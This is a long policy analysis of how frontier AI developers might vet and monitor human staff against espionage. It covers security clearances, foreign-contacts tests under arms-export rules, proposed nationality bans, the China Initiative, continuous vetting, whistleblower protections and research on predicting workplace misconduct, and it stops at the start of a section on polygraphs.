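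Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The government often requires private employees who do sensitive work for it to hold clearances, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. A mandatory rule would be the strictest US limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

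On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and saying officials should decide "who sees what when". Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that large technology companies and independent experts also thought controls would harm national security. The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down.

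Soghoian's objection is strongest against a rule meant to keep a mathematical discovery secret for years, since researchers elsewhere can make the same discovery. It is weaker against temporarily limiting who can see a working attack while software makers fix their products. Vetting could help in that case, because the government would need to keep the secret only for months and few people would need to know it.

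### Citizens, foreign staff and the wait

A clearance requirement would exclude many AI researchers without an investigation, because generally only US citizens are eligible. Lawful permanent residents would be excluded even though export law does not treat them as foreign persons, so they can already work freely on export-controlled technology.

The main exception is a limited access authorisation. Under Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order that governs clearances, an agency with compelling reasons may grant a non-citizen with special expertise access to classified information for a specific project. The person may see only what the government would release to their own country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of their life. In the defence industry, the authorisation goes no higher than Secret, and the employer must show that no suitable citizen is readily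 available.

A British or Canadian specialist working on a single project can meet these conditions. A Chinese researcher rarely would, because the government would release very little to China and could not easily investigate years spent there. Geo News reported that if the NSA's rules took effect, AI companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict key research to American staff. One of the sources told Reuters that the government could classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who could then lose the right to read it.

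Supporters of clearances can reply that few roles need them and that a company can keep its other research open to everyone. This separation works for a classified project with clear boundaries, but it is harder inside a frontier developer, where the people who understand a model's architecture, train it and repair it are often on the same team.

Delay is easier to manage than the personal burden, which lasts longer. An interim clearance may let someone start before the investigation ends, and a company can start them on less sensitive work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which discusses an allied partnership to build advanced AI under US security rules, notes that vetting can involve questions about finances, sexual preferences and drug habits. Researchers might also need permission to attend scientific conferences abroad. Some would accept these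 conditions for a defence project, but others could move to a company or country with fewer requirements.

### Secret evidence and the courts

People who lose a clearance have some protection, mostly through procedures within the government. Executive Order 12968 entitles them to a written explanation as detailed as national security permits, a chance to reply, a personal appearance and an appeal to a panel of at least three people. An agency can deny any of these procedures if it certifies that providing it would damage national security. An applicant may therefore have to answer a charge without learning who made it or exactly what they said.

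The Supreme Court considered such a case in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was an engineer and general manager at a company that made equipment for the armed forces. Officials revoked his clearance over alleged communist associations, relying on informants he never got to question. He lost his job and eventually found work as a draftsman at about a quarter of his old salary. The Court ruled that neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away his livelihood without letting him confront and cross-examine his accusers. It did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a procedure if it were explicitly authorised.

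President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees written reasons and a hearing. They could question witnesses, with exceptions for confidential sources. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), these employees can take their case to an administrative judge and then to an appeal board. An AI engineer who lost a clearance for defence work would normally have this route.

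Courts offer little recourse to people who are refused a clearance. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him one because of a history of drinking and past convictions, some of which he had not disclosed. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board reviewing his dismissal could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the refusal was right. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting who might betray secrets is a task for officials with the relevant expertise. In another case that year the Court left room for constitutional claims, but lower courts have since used *Egan* to reject discrimination suits that would require them to judge whether a clearance decision was right.

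The case for this deference is that open hearings could expose an informant or a surveillance method, and a judge may be unable to assess that danger well. But deference harms people whom officials have misjudged. The harm would be greater if clearances became a condition of working on frontier AI, because a person who loses a clearance today can usually take an unclassified job in the same field.

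The informal help that NSPM-11 envisages could include an agency privately warning a company about an employee. An employee who lost their job over such a warning would have no clearance decision to appeal, and might never learn of the warning. They could sue the company under ordinary employment law, where *Egan* may not apply, but would struggle to prove what had happened. They could also invoke *Greene*, since the memorandum does not explicitly authorise agencies to make someone lose a private-sector job on evidence they cannot challenge. A company that accepts such help could reduce the problem by agreeing with the agency in advance what it may tell the employee and who will hear the employee's reply.

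## Judging foreign ties instead of nationality

A private company cannot read intelligence files, but it can ask its staff about their connections abroad. Nationality is the quickest to check because a passport shows it. In an April 2026 letter, two Republican senators asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed and which roles, if any, they closed to them (Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). Under US arms-export rules, an employer can instead examine a person's actual ties to a country.

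### The substantive-contacts test

The method comes from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of military technology. Suppose an American company has permission to send unclassified radar drawings to a British manufacturer, and some of the manufacturer's engineers are citizens of a third country, or of both Britain and another country. Under the old rules, those engineers often needed separate US approval. Foreign employers objected that this created paperwork and conflicted with their countries' human rights laws, according to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), the notice that changed the policy.

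Since August 2011 the manufacturer has been able to give these engineers access without asking Washington each time. It can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must screen each engineer for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The current text, in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, counts these as substantive contacts:

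- regular travel to the country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- a home there
- a salary or other continuing pay from there
- any other act that suggests a risk of diversion, meaning that the technology could reach someone without permission to have it

Nationality alone does not bar anyone. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from certain countries, the employer must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) listed eight such countries: Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela.

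A contact can be harmless or serious, so the State Department also published guidance on how to weigh each kind, *Implementation Considerations* (2011).

| Tie | What the employer should find out |
|---|---|
| Officials and soldiers | Whether the contact is a customs officer at a port or an agent helping to evade export controls |
| Business | How long it has lasted, whether the firm is genuine, whether it seeks sensitive technology elsewhere |
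| Family | What the relative does, for a government or otherwise |
| Travel | Whether it points to risky relationships in the country |
| Home abroad | The circumstances of ownership and any wider connection to the country |
| Citizenship or office | Whether the employee carries the passport, votes there or has worked for the government |

Past or present work for the government of a restricted country would generally disqualify someone. The other ties require judgment, and the State Department's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the test "a discretionary standard". Employers screen only the people who need access. They keep the records for five years and must show them to the department on request.

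The test takes little time. The State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) estimates that 10,000 organisations would each spend about ten hours on the paperwork. But the test depends heavily on honest answers. One of the 17 questions in the guidance's sample questionnaire is whether any aspect of the employee's relationship with another country would cause them to break company rules, and a spy would answer no. Questions about travel, homes and pay are more useful, because the employer can check some of the answers and a false one is a reason for dismissal.

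In the 2010 public consultation on the change, one commenter cited the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia as a reason to keep nationality or place of birth as the test. The State Department replied in its 2011 notice that the change would not have affected these cases, because all three men were naturalised US citizens, and that all three would have failed the contacts test anyway. The first point is convincing, but the second relies on hindsight. Investigators had uncovered the men's contacts by then, while an employer using a questionnaire would have had to rely on the men to answer truthfully.

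Section 126.18 covers only the staff of approved recipients abroad. A frontier developer in California could adopt the test voluntarily, but it may still need a deemed-export licence for an employee who passes. Nationality also still matters under the rule, because recipients can skip the screening for employees who are citizens only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland.

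### Foreign influence in the clearance guidelines

US security clearances use a related test, Guideline B of SEAD 4. An adjudicator considers whether foreign ties could divide a person's allegiance or let someone pressure them. Relatives, business partners and property abroad can raise this concern, as can a housemate of any citizenship. The adjudicator also considers the country involved, including whether it is known to target Americans for sensitive information.

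The Security Executive Agent lists six conditions that can reduce the concern:

- The foreign contacts' positions, activities and country make it unlikely that the person will have to choose between them and the United States.
- The person's loyalty to the foreign party is minimal, or their ties to the United States are deep and longstanding.
- The contact is casual and infrequent.
- The contact is on US government business, or the head of the agency approved it.
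- The person promptly reported contacts, requests or threats as the agency requires.
- The foreign business or property is too small or routine to give anyone leverage.

The second condition has no counterpart in section 126.18, which lists only ties that count against someone. This gap matters for an AI company because someone with a family, a home and a career in America has more to lose by helping a foreign government, and more reason to report being approached by one.

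Under Guideline C, a US citizen's second citizenship is disqualifying only if it involves a conflict with US interests or an attempt at concealment. SEAD 4 also forbids discrimination by national origin. But generally only US citizens can get a clearance, and this requirement excludes most foreign nationals before an adjudicator weighs their ties.

### Two applicants from China

Suppose two engineers apply to join a team that handles model weights. Both are Chinese citizens with American doctorates, and neither needs an export licence because both are permanent residents of the United States.

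Lin has lived in America for 11 years. Her husband and daughter are US citizens, and the family owns a house in Oakland. Her parents are retired schoolteachers in Chengdu. She phones them every week and visits every other year, and she has no property or income in China.

Zhao rarely speaks to his relatives, but he flies to Shenzhen four times a year and owns a flat there. A Chinese university pays him $3,000 a month for a part-time post, which he left off the company's questionnaire. The company finds his name on the university's website.

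A rule based on nationality would treat them the same. Under the contacts test, the company would presume a risk because Zhao travels regularly to a listed country and has a home, a continuing salary and a professional relationship there. Under Guideline B, his hidden post would count separately from the money. If he had declared the post, the company could have asked him to resign from it and given him work away from the weights in the meantime.

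Lin's case shows a weakness in the arms-export rule. Read literally, "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals includes phone calls to a parent, so nearly every Chinese citizen would fail. The State Department said in 2011 that it did not intend to deny access solely because of family contacts that pose no risk of diversion, and a sensible reviewer would therefore clear Lin. But a nervous compliance officer might still reject her, which would turn the contacts test back into a nationality test. Guideline B suits her case better. Her parents live in a country that targets American technology, which raises the concern, but they hold no official position and her life is in California.

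Lin would need a new review if her brother took a job with China's Ministry of State Security, because the answer could change even if she had not. A nationality rule would let through an engineer born in Ohio who had the same contract with the university as Zhao.

### Why some would count nationality itself

In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026), Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organisation helps companies resist economic espionage, said that Chinese citizens face imprisonment under a 2017 intelligence law if they refuse their government's requests. He also described pressure on families and exit bans, which stop people from leaving China. If a state can compel its citizens to help, an employee's good character offers less protection. The obligation also comes with citizenship, whether or not the person has contacts today.

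China also offers rewards through talent programmes, which recruit scientists and engineers working abroad, sometimes to move to China and sometimes to take a second post while keeping their current job. Lyons said that the programmes offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, with housing, laboratory space and shares in a company. Recruits often do not know that the government is behind the organisation sponsoring them. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, Tromblay (2025) considers insider threats the most damaging route for Chinese espionage, and he includes both the Thousand Talents programme and newer "foreign expert" schemes among them.

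Some officials think exclusion should be the default. At a hearing on the Energy Department's national laboratories, Paul Dabbar, who had overseen them in the first Trump administration, proposed banning nationals of adversary countries and granting waivers where needed. The transcript, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2025), reports about 8,000 Chinese and Russian scientists among 40,000 foreign visitors in a year. The Senate Intelligence Committee had passed a similar ban by 17 votes to 0, but it did not make it into that year's defence bill.

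The practical case for a nationality rule is that it is hard to cheat, because an applicant can hide a bank account or a friendship much more easily than a citizenship. A review of contacts may also miss relatives the applicant has not spoken to for years, even though they can still come under pressure.

But some of the arguments support a rule based on foreign ties rather than nationality. A threat of prison works best on someone who travels to China or has family there, and a contacts review looks for those ties. The senators' letter to AI companies cites a report that China's intelligence service targets ethnic Chinese people abroad and that those with family or money in China are especially vulnerable. Many of these people are US citizens, whom a nationality rule would not cover. Talent programmes also recruit people of any nationality. Lyons's own example is Charles Lieber, the American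 chemist at Harvard, who he said drew $50,000 a month from a Chinese university.

Legal compulsion is therefore the best argument for considering nationality, but it supports asking more questions better than it supports a ban. Lyons wanted companies to be free to check employees for foreign influence, if necessary by overriding California law, but he did not propose a ban and said that policy should target the party-state, not the Chinese people. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, also urged Congress to do much more against Chinese espionage. His list for insider threats at AI companies, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, covered access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, but not nationality.

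### Whom a nationality rule would exclude and miss

Khawam and Schnabel argue against exclusion in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026). They cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. They also cite a finding by the think tank MacroPolo that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

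Another figure, cited from MacroPolo, is that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. This is hard to accept as it stands because China itself employs a great many AI researchers, so the figure probably describes a narrower group.

These numbers are a better measure of dependence on foreign talent than of how many people a ban would exclude. A researcher born in Beijing may have become an American citizen years ago, and one with a Chinese degree may be Canadian. The companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff, but other figures also suggest that the excluded group would be large. Geraldine Richmond, a former Energy Department official, told the 2025 Senate hearing that 60 percent of doctoral-level computer scientists and mathematicians in the United States were born abroad. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reported that students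 from China on temporary visas earned 17 percent of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and that about 87 percent of such graduates have stayed in the United States.

Almost all of these people are harmless, but a nationality rule would treat them all as risks. Khawam and Schnabel expect many would go elsewhere, and China is the main alternative. Such a rule is a real possibility. According to Just Security, administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June 2026 executive order after the industry objected.

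A ban would also miss many spies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, for governments or for commercial gain. Of these, 890 were foreign-born and 583, or 39 percent, were born in the United States. The foreign-born never made up more than about 14 percent of the population in those years, so they were heavily overrepresented, and place of birth is some guide to risk. However, many foreign-born spies were presumably naturalised citizens, like the three men in the arms-export debate, so a rule about current nationality would have missed more than 39 percent. The count excludes spies who were never caught.

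Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, is a Chinese national, and the senators cite him as a warning. A nationality rule would have excluded him, but it would also have excluded every other Chinese engineer at Google. Ding was secretly building a business in China, and a review of his foreign ties at the time might have exposed it, or at least forced him to lie about it.

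### Evidence from the China Initiative

US institutions have already treated links to China as grounds for suspicion. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme of investigations and prosecutions meant to stop Chinese economic espionage. The department dropped the name in early 2022. The programme led to charges against 148 people, according to Yu (2024) in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*. According to Xie and colleagues, about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated and two dozen, or roughly one in six, were prosecuted.

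In most of the academic cases, prosecutors accused researchers of failing to disclose Chinese positions or funding on federal grant applications, not of stealing secrets. They charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up, and a year later a court dismissed all the charges. MIT had paid his legal costs. The University of Tennessee, by contrast, fired Anming Hu after his arrest in 2020, then reinstated him when a judge threw out his case, as Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reported. Other prosecutions succeeded, including that of Lieber, whom a jury convicted in December 2021 of lying to investigators about his Chinese post and of tax offences.

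Researchers have also looked for bias in prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, inferred defendants' ethnicity from their names. The share with Chinese names rose from 17 percent in 1997–2009 to 52 percent afterwards. The increase could reflect profiling, but it could equally reflect more theft on China's behalf.

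Conviction rates are more revealing, because if prosecutors bring weaker cases against one group, those cases should fail more often. According to MIT Technology Review, a 2021 study for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, found that in cases from 1996 to 2020, people of Chinese heritage were more likely to face charges and significantly less likely to be convicted. This suggests that prosecutors acted on thinner evidence against them, but it is not conclusive, since a case can also fail because the defendant is abroad or the evidence is secret. A name also doesn't show whether someone is a Chinese citizen or a third-generation American.

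Xie and colleagues ran the best-known study of the programme's effect on scientists, an online survey that 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities answered between December 2021 and March 2022.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Want to avoid applying for federal grants (among past recipients) | 45% |
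| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Want to contribute to US leadership in science | 89% |

The sample was not random, and the researchers ran the survey for a group founded in response to Chen's arrest. They warn of two likely biases, both of which would exaggerate the damage. The pandemic had also increased hostility towards Asian Americans. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent of respondents pointed to government investigations and 65 percent to anti-Asian hate and violence. The survey is good evidence of widespread fear, but it cannot show how much of that fear the China Initiative caused.

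Xie and colleagues also measured actual departures by tracing changes of affiliation across 2.3 million scientific papers. Scientists were already returning to China in growing numbers before the programme began. By 2018 the annual figure for junior researchers was four to five times its 2005–2010 level. It then rose faster and reached five to six times that level in 2021, except in the life sciences. The timing is consistent with the programme pushing people out, but China was also spending heavily to attract them. The number who left remained very small compared with the number who stayed. Among those who left was Song-Chun Zhu, who directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now leads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

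Some of the evidence that senior professors of Chinese descent have left the United States is weaker than it looks. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) found that about half of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States had seven years' experience or less, and treats this as a sign that tensions had driven out senior people. But the same data show the group growing by about 10 percent a year, fast enough to nearly double in seven years, so about half would be that new even if nobody had left.

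At an AI company, a review of foreign ties can do much of the same harm as a nationality rule. The academic cases were mostly about foreign ties and incomplete forms. Of the 445 survey respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake in their paperwork. A company that hands its Chinese staff a long questionnaire and treats every omission as deceit should expect a similar reaction.

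It can reduce that fear by asking everyone with the same access the same questions, including people born in the United States, and by explaining which answers would cause a problem. It can also let people correct mistakes. Under SEAD 4, it counts in a person's favour if they promptly try in good faith to correct an omission before anyone confronts them with the facts. An engineer who realises a week after filling in the form that they left out an old visiting post in Shanghai then has a reason to report it.

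## Checks and monitoring after hire

Even a complete and honest questionnaire goes out of date. An engineer who had no debts or foreign contacts when hired may later divorce, lose money, fall out with a manager or meet someone who works for a foreign intelligence service. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) describes the case of Benjamin Bishop, a retired US Army officer who held a Top Secret clearance as a defence contractor. In 2011 he met a Chinese student at a conference in Hawaii and began an affair with her. He later emailed her classified information in answer to questions about her research. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, but he listed her under a masculine version of her name.

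### When insiders turn

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people who took documents, data or other resources from the US Defense Department and later pleaded guilty or lost at trial. For 74 of them, it found no evidence that they had chosen the job in order to steal. The other nine may not all have done so either, because that category also covered people who turned down promotions to keep their access. But the study relied on public sources, so it may have missed some people who were planted. For 20 of the 83, a setback at work, such as a demotion or refused leave, contributed to the decision to steal.

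Herbig's study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, more than half were at least 40 when they started. This is consistent with people beginning such offences in mid-career, but age is only a rough guide to how long they had been in the job, since people also start new jobs at 45.

The two studies disagree less about debt than they seem to. Herbig found reports of debt trouble for 33 percent of the 209. Jaros and colleagues concluded that offenders who wanted money acted out of greed, but a quarter of their cases matched the clearance guideline on finances. Neither study counted how many loyal colleagues had similar debts.

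Insiders who steal intellectual property often do so shortly before they leave. Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, report that in 48 cases, over half the insiders stole some of the material within 30 days of their departure. Using 26 cases with exact dates, they estimated that a review of the final 60 days would catch about 70 percent of insiders' last thefts. The estimate is rough, because the curve behind it fitted the data poorly and the sample included only people who had left before anyone discovered the theft. The method also depends on the harm coming after departure, when the thief takes the material elsewhere. An insider who passes training code to a foreign intelligence service every month does the harm while still employed, and may have no plans to leave.

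### Continuous vetting in government

The US government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years, but it has largely replaced these reviews with continuous vetting. Walsh and colleagues list seven categories of data used in this vetting, with more checks for riskier positions. A private employer can get only some of this information.

| Government data | Nearest equivalent for a private employer |
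|---|---|
| Terrorism | Public sanctions lists |
| Foreign travel | Employees' own reports, company travel bookings |
| Suspicious financial activity | None |
| Criminal activity | Commercial searches of court and arrest records |
| Credit | Credit reports, where the law allows |
| Public records | Commercial searches, for example for bankruptcies |
| Agency-specific information | The company's own personnel and security files |

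A new record in one of these categories can trigger an alert. For arrests, the government uses an FBI service called Rap Back, which keeps an employee's fingerprints on file and notifies the agency if police later submit a match. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Process* reported 2,232 alerts during part of 2024 from more than 602,000 enrolled people, or fewer than four per thousand. Of these alerts, 1,258 were for arrests, and others were for warrants and court updates.

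Software raises alerts, but security staff decide whether each one matters and whether the employee had already reported the underlying issue. Serious cases go to an investigator and then an adjudicator. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* shows that the backlog of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, cites a complaint from the contractor ManTech that unresolved alerts had delayed employees' moves into new positions.

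Official figures on the programme may be unreliable. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined continuous-vetting data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86 percent of it was inaccurate or incomplete. The finding concerns what agencies reported about the programme, not the criminal and credit records themselves.

A defence official said that problems that once took years to discover could now be found "in real time", according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. That is plausible for an arrest. But only 25 of the 83 offenders whom Jaros and colleagues studied matched the guideline on criminal conduct, and 21 matched the one on finances. Some of that behaviour would have left no record. Databases also don't record a grudge against a manager or a new friendship.

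### What a private employer can do

A frontier developer can repeat the commercial checks it ran at hiring, rescreen staff whenever a sanctions list changes, and ask staff to report changes in their own circumstances. Government staff must report certain facts about themselves and worrying behaviour by others. A company could limit required reports to travel to specified countries, outside jobs, foreign posts or payments, and approaches from strangers who ask about an employee's work. The Software Engineering Institute (2013) recommends a foreign-travel policy in its advice on thefts that benefit foreign organisations.

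As Bishop's forms show, people can lie on such reports, so they are mainly useful with honest staff. An engineer who reports a suspicious recruiter early has done nothing wrong, and the company can warn colleagues whom the same recruiter may contact. But if she loses her access for a month every time she reports a visit to her parents, she and her colleagues will report less.

Colleagues often know that something is wrong, too. In 32 of the 83 Defense Department cases, someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. Hindsight may inflate the first number, since almost anyone's behaviour can look odd after an arrest. More strikingly, 21 offenders had talked about what they were doing to someone outside the plot, usually a friend or a colleague. A confidential channel gives that person a way to report it.

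NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015), a guide from Britain's protective-security agency, notes that line managers are often the first to notice unusual behaviour and can step in before a problem becomes serious. It also lists poor management and ineffective grievance processes among the causes of insider acts. Because many offenders had suffered a setback at work, giving employees a fair hearing over something like a lost promotion may improve security as much as another records search.

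Access logs record which account opened which files, when and from where. Moore and colleagues point out that it is practical for a company to log everyone's access, but not to examine everyone's logs closely all the time. They propose a closer review when someone resigns, in which the personnel department tells the IT staff, who check that person's past access to valuable material and report anything suspicious to the managers responsible for the data. The company must already have logs covering the whole review period, because some people leave the day they resign. Logs cannot record what an employee has memorised, and ten of the 83 offenders took information out that way.

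A change of role also calls for a review. Someone who moves from a product team to one that handles model weights may have passed only the checks for the old job. The company should run the missing checks before granting the new access and cancel the permissions the person no longer needs. It should also ask about requests for access that have no clear link to a person's work, since Martin and Mercer warn that active insiders may find ways to get access well beyond their role.

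### One alert from trigger to outcome

Dana, a hypothetical engineer, tests AI models. At 1.40 on a Sunday morning, her account copies 3,000 files of test results, about fifty times its usual daily total, over a connection from Lisbon. Monitoring software flags the volume, time and location.

The analyst on duty sees the account number but not the account holder's name. He first checks where the files went and finds they moved from one company server to another. A work order from Thursday assigned that account to transfer the archive before Monday, which explains the size and hour of the transfer. To rule out a stolen password, he asks for the account holder's name and calls her on the number in the staff directory. The account holder, Dana, confirms she ran the transfer while staying with her sister. The leave calendar shows an approved holiday in Portugal, though she forgot to file the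 travel form.

The analyst should then record the explanation, remind her about the form and close the alert without adding anything to her personnel file. He has no reason to read her messages or investigate her sister, because no questions about the transfer remain.

If the files had gone to a private storage account, the company could have suspended Dana's access and brought in a lawyer and the personnel department. If she had said she was asleep at 1.40, she would have been a victim, and the company would have had to find the intruder.

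### Limits on monitoring in US law

US employers have wide freedom to monitor their own systems. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally prohibits intercepting messages in transit, but it allows interception if one party consents, and companies usually get that consent by having staff acknowledge a monitoring policy. An employer that runs its own email system may also read the messages stored on it. Private accounts have more protection. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a federal court in New York held that an employer had broken the law by opening a former employee's personal email, even though he had left his login details saved on a work computer.

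State law can be stricter. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it. New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together over pay or working conditions. It does not cover managers and supervisors. An employer generally may not spy on such activity or give the impression of doing so. Software that flags unusual copying is therefore much safer legally than software that searches staff chats for "petition" or "overtime". The Act gives employees weaker protection when their concern is that a model could harm the public, because that concern is not necessarily about their own working conditions.

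### Staff who raise safety concerns

The logs of an engineer preparing to report a dangerous model can look much like those of one preparing to steal it. A would-be whistleblower may open test results from other projects, save copies and write to outsiders, and she may be angry with management. Researchers sometimes group the two together. The 83 offenders in Jaros and colleagues' study include Thomas Drake, an NSA official who opposed domestic surveillance and first complained through official channels. In 2011 prosecutors dropped the felony charges against him in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. City Security Magazine's *The changing face of Insider Risk* includes Jeffrey Wigand, a tobacco-industry whistleblower, in its discussion of insiders, though it acknowledges that in such a case the company may be the wrongdoer.

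California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

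Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. They do not cover disclosures to journalists. SB 53 gives no general right to take company files, although the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official solely to report a suspected violation of law.

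A company can reduce the risk of retaliation through separation of duties, meaning that no single person can open an investigation, carry it out and decide the result. The analyst who reviews logs would need approval from a lawyer outside the employee's chain of command before reading any messages. A manager named in a complaint could not order a review of the person who made it. The insider-risk team could not search the safety channel's records, including the logs of who had visited it, because the channel would then not be anonymous. Moore and colleagues' procedure for departing staff falls short here because it reports suspicious access to the managers responsible for the data, who may be the subject of a safety complaint.

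Before the company punishes an employee, someone has to check whether that person recently reported a concern. An outside lawyer could compare the disciplinary records with the reports of concerns without telling the security team who made a report. Even then, everyone involved may answer to the same chief executive, so an auditor who reports to the board should be able to see every search and who requested it. An employee who reports a dangerous model and also sends its weights to a competitor is protected only for the report.

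## How well vetting predicts who will misuse access

An employer that rejects someone over an old conviction or a large debt is predicting how that person will behave. Researchers can rarely test such predictions against espionage, because too few spies are known. They have instead measured more common outcomes, such as new arrests, dismissals and theft from employers. An AI company has to judge how closely these resemble copying model weights.

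### Criminal records, credit reports and integrity tests

A criminal record predicts further arrests, but less so as it ages. *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009) followed about 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980. People arrested for robbery at 18 were at first much more likely than others their age to be arrested again, but after 7.7 years without another arrest, their risk had fallen to the average for their age. This took 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 years for burglary. An employer worried about ordinary crime therefore gains almost nothing by rejecting a 35-year-old whose only arrest was for burglary at 18.

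Misconduct at work is closer to what an AI company fears, and convictions predict it even less well. *Predicting the Counterproductive Employee in a Child-to-Adult Prospective Study* (Roberts et al., 2007) used data on about 930 people in Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had tracked since childhood. At 26, the participants reported whether they had done things like stealing from an employer. Those convicted before they started work were no more likely to report such misconduct. But the convictions were mostly for youthful offences, so an employer can infer little from this result about someone convicted of fraud at 40.

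Research on credit reports is thinner. Laura Bryan and Jerry Palmer (2012) found no relationship between the credit histories of 178 financial services employees and their appraisals or dismissals. Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues (2012) found that people with better credit scores did their jobs somewhat better but were no less likely to break workplace rules. Samples this small can easily miss a weak effect. Neither study tested the main worry in security vetting, that debt makes people easier to recruit. Herbig's count of spies in debt can't establish this either, because it had no comparison group.

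Integrity tests are questionnaires that ask applicants about past dishonesty, or about attitudes such as whether everyone steals a little from work. They have the largest body of research. In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) combined 104 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when researchers used company records, and 0.11 when other people, such as supervisors, reported it.

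The gap probably has two causes. People who admit to petty theft on one questionnaire tend to admit to it on another, which inflates the first figure. Company records miss most of what employees get away with, which lowers the second. Studies by the companies that sell the tests also found a higher correlation with job performance (0.27) than studies by others (0.12). A planted agent taking one of these tests would also know which answers to give.

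### The polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. US law bars most private employers from using it, but intelligence agencies rely on it to vet their own staff. It is the only vetting tool that scientists have evaluated specifically for detecting spies.

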